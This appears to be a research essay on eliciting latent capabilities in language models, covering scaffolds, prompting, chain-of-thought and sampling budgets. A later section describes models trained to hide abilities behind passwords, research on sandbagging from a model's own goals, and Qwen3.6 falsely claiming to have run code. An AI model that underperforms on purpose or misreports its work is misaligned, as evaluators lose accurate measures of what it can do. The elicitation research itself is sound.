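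One could describe these gaps as the benefit of SWE-agent or as the harm done by the other scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that many scaffolds would have looked amazing if they had compared everything with one that offered no tools.

In February 2026, METR compared several good scaffolds and found no significant difference. Some readers had suspected that METR's time horizons were too low, because it mostly used two general scaffolds of its own, while Anthropic and OpenAI had put great effort into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex. So METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them.

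To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, METR used a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on randomly redrawn samples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or roughly half, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so each commercial product was compared with a strong baseline, the better of METR's two scaffolds for its model. The products are normally used with a person checking in regularly, and in these tests GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. METR thinks that small changes to the products' prompts could have made them moderately better. The non-significant result doesn't rule out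 a moderate effect, but it makes a hidden doubling or tripling of these two models' time horizons look unlikely.

At first sight, Starace's comparison on general-assistant tasks suggests the opposite. Starace registered the hypotheses and design before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select a flattering result afterwards. The largest gap was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the scaffold that uses a planner, an actor and a rater.

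But the ReAct agents had to operate a web browser, while the agents in the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The 28 points therefore combine the effects of the scaffold's structure and its tools. The third scaffold, in which the model writes a full plan and then carries it out, used the same tools as the planner-actor-rater design. In Starace's statistical analysis, these two scaffolds gave Opus 4.7 almost the same advantage over ReAct. That advantage may come from the tools, the planning stage they share, or both.

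Comparing only the two scaffolds with identical tools better isolates the effect of structure, and the results are mixed. On the harder tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86% with the plan-first scaffold, which plans and then acts, and 75% with the planner, actor and rater. On the easier tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 85% and 84%, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 23% on the easier tasks with the plan-first scaffold, far below its score with either of the other two scaffolds. Starace switched off reasoning mode for every model to control costs, and a scaffold that forces a model to plan may add less when the model already reasons at length.

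### Small faults on long tasks

When tasks are long, switching between well-developed scaffolds can change a model's score substantially. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models in the same four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude Code and Codex with the models they were built for. The biggest gaps between strong models' results appeared on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks with a limit of eight hours each. Claude Opus 5 completed 57% of the tasks in the OpenHands scaffold and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra completed 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Claude would therefore have led GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in a test that used only OpenHands, and trailed it by 30 in a test that used only PI.

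The run records explain some of these differences, and the causes are often mundane. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so an agent that starts a program that never finishes can wait until its own time runs out. This happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra usually avoided this by setting its own time limits. OpenHands, by contrast, ends a run after several identical failures. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept leaving out a required part of an editing command. In one case OpenHands stopped Kimi K3 after it had finished its design but before it had written any code, though the same design passed in two other harnesses.

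With 63 tasks and one scored run for each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about six points, so small differences between harnesses could easily be noise. The 27-point gap for Claude Opus 5 is too large to dismiss as noise. On the other two benchmarks, which cover general computer use and professional work, its scores varied by about 11 points. One plausible reason for the difference is that a long task gives a minor fault more chances to ruin the result.

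Not every test of agents finds such gaps. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. But tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, also found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time.

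Such results depend on how many tokens the testers let the agents use. If one agent needs 40 times as many tokens as another to solve a task, its score won't show the inefficiency under a high limit, but it would fail under a low one. Two teams could therefore test the same scaffolds honestly and reach different conclusions about whether scaffolds matter.

### Paying for more attempts

The most striking gain from a larger budget comes from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with a plain prompt, and it solved 9% of the public test puzzles (*OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). Greenblatt reached 50% with the same model after about six days of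 work (*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, 2024).

Greenblatt gave GPT-4o each puzzle as an image and in several text versions, along with handwritten examples of careful reasoning. The model then wrote about 5,000 short programs per puzzle, each an attempt to carry out the hidden rule. Software ran these programs on the example grids to check their output. Greenblatt took the 12 most promising programs, showed GPT-4o what each had produced, and asked for corrections, which yielded about 3,000 more programs. Among the programs that got every example right, Greenblatt counted the answers they gave for the new grid and submitted the three most common.

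| Method | Programs per puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1,024 | 25% |
| Best prompt | 1,024 | 30% |
| Best prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| Four prompts combined | 5,120 | 37% |
| Four prompts combined, plus corrections | About 8,000 | 50% |

Much of the gain came from generating more programs, since each doubling of their number added about 3 points. But Greenblatt estimated that the first prompt alone would have needed 1.5 million programs per puzzle to reach 50%, so the better prompts and the corrections together cut the number of programs needed by a factor of roughly 180. This is the same kind of conversion as a compute-equivalent gain, except that it measures computing power used for answering instead of training.

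Greenblatt tested a random 100 puzzles, so the score has a standard error of 5 points. The method also used over 1,000 times as much computing power per puzzle as earlier work on the benchmark. The 50% score and the 9% score from a plain prompt therefore come from the same weights, but with very different amounts of computing power. Greenblatt later added that earlier systems had comparable scores on the public puzzles, which weakens the title's claim to a record. Training has since produced higher scores than this method did, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 97.5% on the same benchmark under rules that count only the model's own performance, as the news site The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

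A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. In a set of optimisation tasks from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find instructions that would make a smaller model write poems that a hidden judge would rate highly. It could request a limited number of ratings from the judge, and it used a smaller share of them as the limit rose. Researchers roughly doubled its score at every limit by making two changes. They told the agent that high scores were possible and suggested ways to search for them. They also replaced the agent with a fresh copy after each submission and gave the new copy a summary of the work so far.

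Telling the agent to work harder was much less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs, Opus 4.6 eventually reported that it had run out of useful ideas, and on average these runs had more than half of their ratings unused. The doubling does include some outside help, though, because the prompt told the agent that near-perfect scores were achievable and that a score of about 4 was far from the best, which someone with a new problem would not normally know.

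### Methods that fit only one test

A scaffold can also contain part of the solution. ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzle benchmark, consists of small games whose rules the player must discover. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-crafted scaffold, scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the ingenuity behind the first score evidently came from the builders.

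Other improvements on the same benchmark are much more general. The benchmark's harness used to delete the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost what it had learned early in a game. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the company kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. Neither setting contains any knowledge of the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from a standard harness and from another that includes both features. One could call the increase better elicitation or the repair of a faulty test, but the model's weights were the same in either case.

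Most scaffolds fall between these two cases, and it is often hard to tell where. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the specialised scaffolds in their data may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to work well elsewhere. Greenblatt similarly worried that a lot of elicitation work could greatly raise ARC-AGI scores without helping on more realistic tasks. A large gain on one benchmark is therefore good evidence that the method could cause a jump on that benchmark's chart, but much weaker evidence that the model became more useful.

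A jump also requires the methods in use to improve over time, which most of these comparisons don't measure because they compare good and bad scaffolds available in the same period. Gundlach and colleagues say they lack the data to estimate how scaffolds have improved over the years or how much more they could improve. They compare their largest effect, a hundredfold saving in cost, to about two years of ordinary progress, since the price of a given level of performance typically falls about tenfold a year. But the hundredfold figure measures the difference between two scaffolds, not how fast either improved. If testers had used the better scaffold all along, it would have raised every score on the chart without causing a jump.

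## When a prompt raises a score, was the ability already there?

When a prompt raises a score, most of the ability was usually already there. If the prompt only makes clear what task the tester wants, the ability came from training. A prompt can also get the model to write out steps, which lets it compute more before it answers. If the model works out those steps itself, the ability still came from training, provided the analyst accounts for the extra computation. If the prompt explains how to solve the problem, some of the ability came from whoever wrote the prompt.

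Many prompts affect a model in several ways at once. A worked arithmetic example shows the model what sort of answer the tester expects, demonstrates a method, and leads it to write out its own steps. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to change one while holding the others fixed.

Whether the ability was already there depends on how much of the information in a correct answer came from the model's weights and how much came from outside. Asking whether the model could have got the higher score on the day its training ended doesn't help, because the answer is always yes, even if the prompt contains the answer key.

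### Making the task clear

Many questions have several reasonable replies. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which one could answer with "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem". A single solved example can show the model which kind of reply to give without teaching it any arithmetic.

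Wording alone can do the same. GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers correctly 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% with a prompt in the style of Python documentation and no examples. The Python-style prompt didn't explain how to sort, so whatever produced the extra correct answers was already in the weights.

It is less clear what ability GPT-3 already had. It may have had no general procedure for sorting and instead relied on traces of the many short sorted lists in programming tutorials, which a Python-style prompt resembles. The ability behind the 76% score would still date from training, but it would be narrower than sorting in general. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes a similar case with ciphers that shift each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Models did well with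 shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others.

Grammar is a better-controlled case. Earlier researchers tested whether models could handle clauses nested inside other clauses. A typical hard item might begin "The keys that the man near the cabinets", and the model has to prefer "holds" to "hold" to match "man", although the other two nouns are plural. Models did worse than chance on the hardest sentences, and people did better. But the people had done 40 practice trials and received feedback on every answer, while the models had received no examples or instructions.

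Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, made the comparison fairer. Without a prompt, DeepMind's model Chinchilla also did worse than chance on two difficult types of sentence. Lampinen then put two correct sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy," before each question. Both were simpler than the hard test items. With these, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people on every type of sentence. With eight sentences, its error rate fell below 10% for every type.

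The examples might have taught Chinchilla the grammar, so Lampinen also tried eight sentences with no nesting, such as "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows." Chinchilla still did much better than people on the hardest type, though nested examples helped somewhat more. Lampinen concludes that the prompt mainly signalled that grammatical sentences would follow. A model trained on internet text has learned to continue careless forum comments as well as careful prose, and without context there is little to steer it towards the careful prose.

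The comparison with people is rough because they did a slightly different task in Italian, but this doesn't affect the comparison between prompts. The human data also offer a useful parallel. In a small sample, people were not clearly better than chance the first time they met the hardest sentences, even after the practice trials. Few would conclude from this that they didn't know the grammar of their own language.

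### Supplying part of the solution

A prompt can also contain the whole procedure. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" became "yn". The worked examples in the prompt spelled out every step, and the model only had to repeat those steps with new names. These examples raised the largest LaMDA model's score from 5.8% to 77.5%, while the smallest model's score stayed below 2%.

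So the prompt supplied the procedure, but the ability to follow it came from training, and the smallest model lacked that ability. The largest PaLM model could even extend the procedure to longer names, solving 63% of four-word names after seeing only two-word ones.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a way to divide the credit. They define the complexity of a task as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. They then define a second complexity, for programs that can also use the model's weights. The difference between the two is the amount of information that the model contains about the task:

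information in the model = shortest program without the model − shortest program with the model

For joining last letters, this difference is close to zero, because one line of ordinary code can do it without any model. But nobody knows a short program that can read and solve school word problems without a model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) that raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model, to 72.2% on the GSM8K word problems. Before adaptation, none of their three models scored above 29.6%. A program that short can't contain a general method for understanding word problems, so most of what the model needed must have been in its weights.

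The formula can't give an exact split. No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so researchers can only report the shortest they have found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also have no good estimate of how long a program would have to be without the model. But the formula explains why a short prompt is better evidence of an existing ability when the task has no short solution.

A scaffold can supply information too, by rejecting wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Over 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

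1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99%

A checker that recognises correct answers would therefore make a nearly hopeless model nearly perfect. How much of that improvement is due to the checker depends on how much of the searching it does. If a question has four options and the checker has the answer key, trying every option will always find the right answer, and the model contributes nothing.

The balance is very different when the model has to write a program. A keyboard with 95 characters can produce about 10^99 different 50-character strings. Picking one of them takes about 328 bits of information, while picking one of 8,000 candidates takes only 13. So if a model produces a correct 50-character program in 8,000 attempts, the model has done most of the narrowing down, even if a billion other programs would also have worked. Greenblatt's high ARC-AGI score with GPT-4o came from this kind of sampling, so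 most of that ability dates from training.

### Why writing out steps helps

Chain-of-thought prompts make a model write more before it answers, so the benefit could come from the extra length alone. Wei and colleagues tested this by having LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. In another test, they put the reasoning after the answer in the prompt's examples, so the prompt contained the same information but LaMDA couldn't use its own steps to reach its answer.

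| What LaMDA wrote | Word problems (GSM8K) | Coin flips | Last letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 49.0% | 5.8% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 50.7% | 7.2% |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1% | 50.2% | 0.0% |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3% | 99.6% | 77.5% |

In the coin-flip task, the model reads who flips a coin and who doesn't, then answers whether the coin is still heads up, so guessing scores 50%. On all three tests, LaMDA gained substantially only when it wrote real steps before answering. Neither the extra length nor the information in the examples was enough.

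The control is imperfect because the dots matched the length of an equation, which is usually shorter than a worked solution. But *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also gained nothing from filler text on common benchmarks.

Some newer models do gain from filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler raised the score of DeepSeek V3, an open model, from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. They could also read intermediate results from the model's internal state while it processed the filler. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports a smaller gain for Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics, from 45% to 51%. For these models, extra length probably explains some of the benefit of written steps.

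Theory helps explain why real steps can do more than dots. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. In one pass, a transformer can do many calculations side by side but only a limited number one after another. Some problems need a long chain of calculations that each depend on the last, such as following five cups through hundreds of swaps. If the model writes down where the cups are after each swap, that text becomes part of its input, so the model can continue from there instead of starting again.

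*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a precise version of this for transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Without written steps, these transformers can solve only problems that very shallow circuits of logic gates can solve, but with T written steps they can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. In experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on serial tasks, including one much like the cups.

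*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little if its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 steps for an input of 1,000 tokens), but much more if the number is proportional to that length. Filler tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel without lengthening the chain. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), a transformer with a fixed number of layers and plenty of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class that certain circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most theorists believe that tracking the cups is not in this class.

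These proofs are about what a transformer could do with suitable weights, which training may not find. They also concern problems that can grow without limit. The juggler problem that GPT-3 got wrong needs only two halvings, which a large transformer should have enough layers to do in one pass. So GPT-3 probably failed because it had learned each step from its training text but had not learned to do both without writing anything down.

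The prompt "Let's think step by step" contains no information about arithmetic. A model that needs to write out its steps is like a person who can do long multiplication only on paper. We would normally say that this person can multiply but needs paper.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Nobody knew in advance what GPT-3 could do. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability and then testing how much of that ability different methods recover.

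In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. They also built a second kind designed to resist elicitation. On multiple-choice questions, prompting without the password recovered the hidden ability of both kinds. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it in the more resistant models.

The researchers recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the access it requires. It may work well partly because hiding an ability leaves most of it intact. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying abilities. It mostly added a thin "wrapper" that controlled whether the model used them, and a few steps of further training on a related task could restore a suppressed ability.

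But password-locked models may be too easy a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning could be harder to elicit than one trained to respond to a password. These experiments also don't show whether abilities that nobody hid, like GPT-3's, are easier or harder to find than hidden ones.

Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness. It can teach a model something new. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start with the same score and both improve with training. Researchers may be able to tell them apart by restricting how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (a model's individual weights) closed up to half the gap between the original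 model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it.

If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold 200 bytes. That is far too little to store the knowledge needed to answer varied questions, so the training must mostly have brought out what was already in the model. As with prompts, the argument is weaker for tasks with short solutions, because instructions for a task like joining last letters fit easily in 200 bytes.

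*Bits That Count* (2026) measures how much useful information a model absorbs from the training data, rather than how many parameters change. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out an existing ability. Controlled experiments confirmed that the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

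### With enough help, is every ability latent?

A sceptic could object that if latent capability means whatever a model could do with unlimited help, then nearly every model has nearly every ability. If a model can follow simple instructions reliably, and its scaffold gives it memory, a long enough manual could guide it through any computation. Even a program that types at random would eventually produce a proof of any provable theorem, and a checker could identify it.

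Experiments on hidden behaviours show the same problem on a small scale. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied Qwen3.6, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. They trained it to do this more often while updating only 5% of a small set of added parameters, which had 64% of the effect of updating all of them. The same restricted training had no measurable effect when they tried to make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, which it was not known to do. The difference disappeared when they updated all the added parameters, because the model then learned all three behaviours, and it learned none when they updated too few.

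These results show what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Another open model, Gemma, needed far more parameters to learn to answer English questions in Greek than to express distress, although it could presumably write Greek if asked. But the results do show that the amount of help has to be limited, because with enough training a new behaviour looks the same as an old one.

The reply to the sceptic is that latent capability is always relative to a stated budget. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define such a budget for information, calling a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if a program of at most b bits gets the model to a score of at least δ. A complete budget must also limit compute, such as tokens or attempts per question, and labour, meaning the time and skill people spend finding the method.

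A budget for information or computing power doesn't measure how hard a prompt is to find. Wei and colleagues also tried to write worked examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors failed despite their best efforts, and a third wrote a prompt that solved the task perfectly. The successful prompt contained little information and needed little computing power, but finding it took skill or luck. The program length in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure doesn't account for the search that produced the program.

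A budget also makes claims about latent capability more specific. GPT-3 can sort five integers with 28% accuracy if testers may use only the plain-English description, and with at least 76% accuracy if they may use any short prompt an expert can think of.

### What remains arbitrary

No budget is uniquely right. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled value for it in bits, so they plotted performance against program length and left the choice to the reader. With a large enough budget, even most reinforcement learning would count as elicitation.

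The purpose of a test can narrow the choice. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* considers testers who stand in for people trying to misuse a model. The testers' elicitation is good enough if they have at least as much labour and skill as the people they represent. A hundred full-time contractors might therefore adequately represent lone terrorists, but not everyone who experiments with open models.

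Limits on labour are especially hard to define because people's knowledge improves. A tester with a week to work on GPT-3 might have missed step-by-step prompting in June 2020, but probably not in 2023. If the limit includes the time needed to find the method, GPT-3's latent capability grew between those dates. If it includes only the time needed to use the method, the capability was there from the start, although nobody could have measured it then.

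A chart of what training achieved should count only the resources needed to use a prompting method. Otherwise, a discovery about prompting would again look like an improvement in the model. A safety test should also count the resources needed to find the method, because attackers have to find it too. They need fewer resources as researchers publish better methods, which is why Redwood Research recommends repeating tests on the same model.

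Philosophers have faced similar problems with human abilities, and one long-standing account holds that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. It is hard to say what trying means for a language model. Chinchilla without a prompt was predicting text, and it isn't obvious that it was trying to be grammatical. When the account is applied to models, elicitation takes the place of trying, and the budget specifies how much effort the testers put into it.

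Success also has to be repeatable. A darts player who hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws doesn't have the ability to hit it. Holtzman and Tan similarly hold that a surprising new behaviour discovered by prompting should become predictable once people know how to produce it. By this standard, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts lacks the ability on its own, but has it when given a checker and 5,000 attempts.

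Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Lampinen finds the distinction useful for models but notes the criticism that claims about competence can't be proved false, since a defender can blame any failure on the circumstances. A budget only partly answers this criticism, because nobody can try every prompt of 4,358 bits. But if the budget is a week's work by a skilled team, several teams can each try for a week, and their failures count as evidence against the claim.

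Philosophers also separate a general ability from the opportunity to use it. A pianist can play the piano even when there isn't one in the room. Similarly, GPT-3 had a general ability to solve some word problems in June 2020, but someone who didn't know about worked examples had little opportunity to use it.

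## Do new prompting methods help old models as much as new ones?

New prompting methods often help some models far more than others. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting, the best-studied case, greatly improved the largest models but did nothing for most small ones or made them worse. It helped newer models less, because developers had trained them to write out their steps unprompted.

If a prompting method added the same number of points to every model, an analyst could measure the gain on one old model, add it to the other old models' scores, and see how much of the jump remained. When the gain varies, the analyst has to retest every model, and part of the jump may come only from combining a particular model with a particular method, which statisticians call an interaction.

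### Small models got worse

Wei and colleagues tested several families of models in different sizes. These are some of their scores on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Model | Weights | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
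| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense, and often didn't reach an answer that a program could score. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-weight PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The largest PaLM converted the 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

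The threshold is less sharp than that conclusion suggests. Written steps raised the middle PaLM model's score by 20 points on GSM8K and from 7.3% to 73.7% on MultiArith, the easier set of arithmetic problems. Even the smallest PaLM model rose from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith.

The GPT-3 rows also mix the effects of size and training. The smaller models came from an earlier series, while the largest, text-davinci-002, had received further training. Tests by Kojima and colleagues showed that this training made written steps far more effective. The LaMDA and PaLM rows are therefore better evidence about the effect of size.

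Wei and colleagues suggest that written steps help most when the task takes several steps, the model is large, and scores under ordinary prompting rise little with model size. They present these conditions as intuitions, but their results mostly fit them. On problems that need only one step, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% whether or not the examples included written steps, so it had little room to improve.

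Flat scores can mislead anyone reading a chart, because they make it look as if models aren't getting better at a task. With ordinary examples in the prompt, five LaMDA models ranging from 420 million to 137 billion weights all scored between 5% and 9% on MultiArith. When the examples included written steps, the same models scored 1.5%, 1.8%, 2.4%, 32.4% and 44.9%, from smallest to largest. A researcher who saw only the first set of scores could have concluded that making the model about 300 times larger didn't help it solve arithmetic problems.

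### Emergent under which prompt?

Some researchers took sudden improvements with model size as a sign that larger models gain abilities nobody can predict. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Scores stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. The survey lists dozens of cases and warns that dangerous behaviour could appear in the same way.

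But each of those scores came from a particular method, which for most of the tasks was few-shot prompting. The survey defines the ability to do a task "via few-shot prompting" as emergent if scores follow this pattern. It also counts a method, such as chain-of-thought prompting, as emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough.

The size at which an ability appears can therefore change with the method. PaLM's scores on MultiArith are a clear example:

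| Prompt | 8 billion weights | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with answers only | 4.2% | 7.3% | 42.2% |
| Examples with steps | 15.8% | 73.7% | 94.7% |

With ordinary examples, nearly all the improvement comes between the middle and largest models, but with written steps, most of it comes between the smallest and middle models. The choice of prompt therefore changes which pair of models someone would study to explain the jump.

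Training can also change how large a model must be to gain an ability. Wei, Tay and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-weight PaLM beat random guessing while two much larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, did not. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions at first seemed to work only with 68 billion weights or more, but other researchers later got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Wei, Tay and colleagues therefore warn that the size at which an ability first appears is not fixed.

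### Steeper curves and reversed ones

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks that Suzgun and colleagues published in 2022. As *Chain of Code* (2023) explains, they selected the tasks because language models found them difficult. The tasks range from multi-step arithmetic to recommending films. *UL2* (2022) compares direct answers with written steps on this set and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. All three models below had extra training in following instructions:

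| Model | Weights | BIG-Bench Hard, direct | BIG-Bench Hard, steps | MMLU, direct | MMLU, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | 45.3 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 48.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 62 billion | 47.5 | 44.9 | 59.6 | 56.9 |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | 57.9 | 66.3 | 73.5 | 70.9 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the larger PaLM model outscores the smaller one by 10 points with direct answers and by 21 with written steps, so the prompt roughly doubles the apparent benefit of size. On MMLU, the gap is 14 points with either prompt, and written steps lower the scores of all three models. Whether a method helps large models more therefore also depends on the test.

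Whether a new prompting method helps an old model also depends on what the tester combines it with. In a brief experiment with a 20-billion-weight model, *UL2* reports a score of 55.4 for direct answers and 53.9 for written steps. Sampling several chains of steps and taking the most common answer raised the second score to 57.1. A tester who tried only a single chain would have concluded that the model was too small to benefit from written steps.

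*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that on BIG-Bench Hard, worked examples with logically invalid steps did almost as well as valid ones, and better than examples with answers only. This may explain why small models gain so little. If the logic in the examples hardly matters, most of the reasoning must come from the model, and a small model may not reason well enough to benefit from the prompt.

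A prompt can even change whether larger models do better or worse than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected eleven tasks on which larger models did worse. In one, the model has to treat "998+109" as text and give its first digit. The right answer is 9, but a model that adds the numbers gets 1,107 and answers 1. So a model that adds well but follows instructions poorly can do worse than one that guesses.

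Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran these tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scores still fell with size on only four of the eleven tasks, and on six others they fell and then rose. With one solved example in the prompt, scores on three of the four remaining tasks also fell and then rose, and scores on the fourth were flat. With an example that included written steps, scores on four tasks rose at every increase in size, though on one of them this was mainly because the steps had made the smaller models worse.

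### Can anyone predict the gain?

Wei and colleagues thought that one couldn't predict the success of chain-of-thought prompting by extrapolating from small models. Later work with many more models found that one often can. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. A few underlying numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation in those scores, so the researchers used them as a measure of general capability. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores on each harder task:

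accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + βS))

Here S is the model's capability, simplified to a single number, and α and β set the position and steepness of the curve. The researchers fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. Scores on several supposedly emergent tasks followed a smooth curve. A smooth but steep curve looks like a sudden jump when there are only five models spread over a very wide range of sizes.

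Ruan and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting by fitting one curve to GSM8K scores from prompts with ordinary examples and another to scores from prompts whose examples included written steps. The gap between the curves is the expected gain at each level of capability. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted this gain fairly accurately for stronger ones.

The S shape accounts for part of the pattern in Wei and colleagues' results. Suppose a method multiplies the odds of a right answer by four for every model. A model that scored 2% would then score about 8%, one at 30% would score 63%, and one at 95% would score 99%. In percentage points, the middle model gains far more than the other two, even though the odds changed by the same factor for all three. This can't be the whole explanation, because written steps lowered the scores of many small models, and quadrupling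 the odds never lowers a score.

The gain also depends on what a model is good at. In the fitted curves, general knowledge and programming ability mattered much more when models wrote out their steps than when they didn't. Two old models that score the same on a mathematics test with an ordinary prompt could therefore gain quite different amounts from the same new prompt.

This helps an analyst estimate how much a known method would have helped an old model that nobody can test any more. It is less useful for forecasting, because Ruan and colleagues could draw the second curve only after someone had invented chain-of-thought prompting and tried it on dozens of models.

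### When models write the steps unprompted

Once a method works, developers can train models to use it without a special prompt. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much effect the prompt still had on three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion weights. Mathstral was built for mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with improved reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is a general model with no such specialisation.

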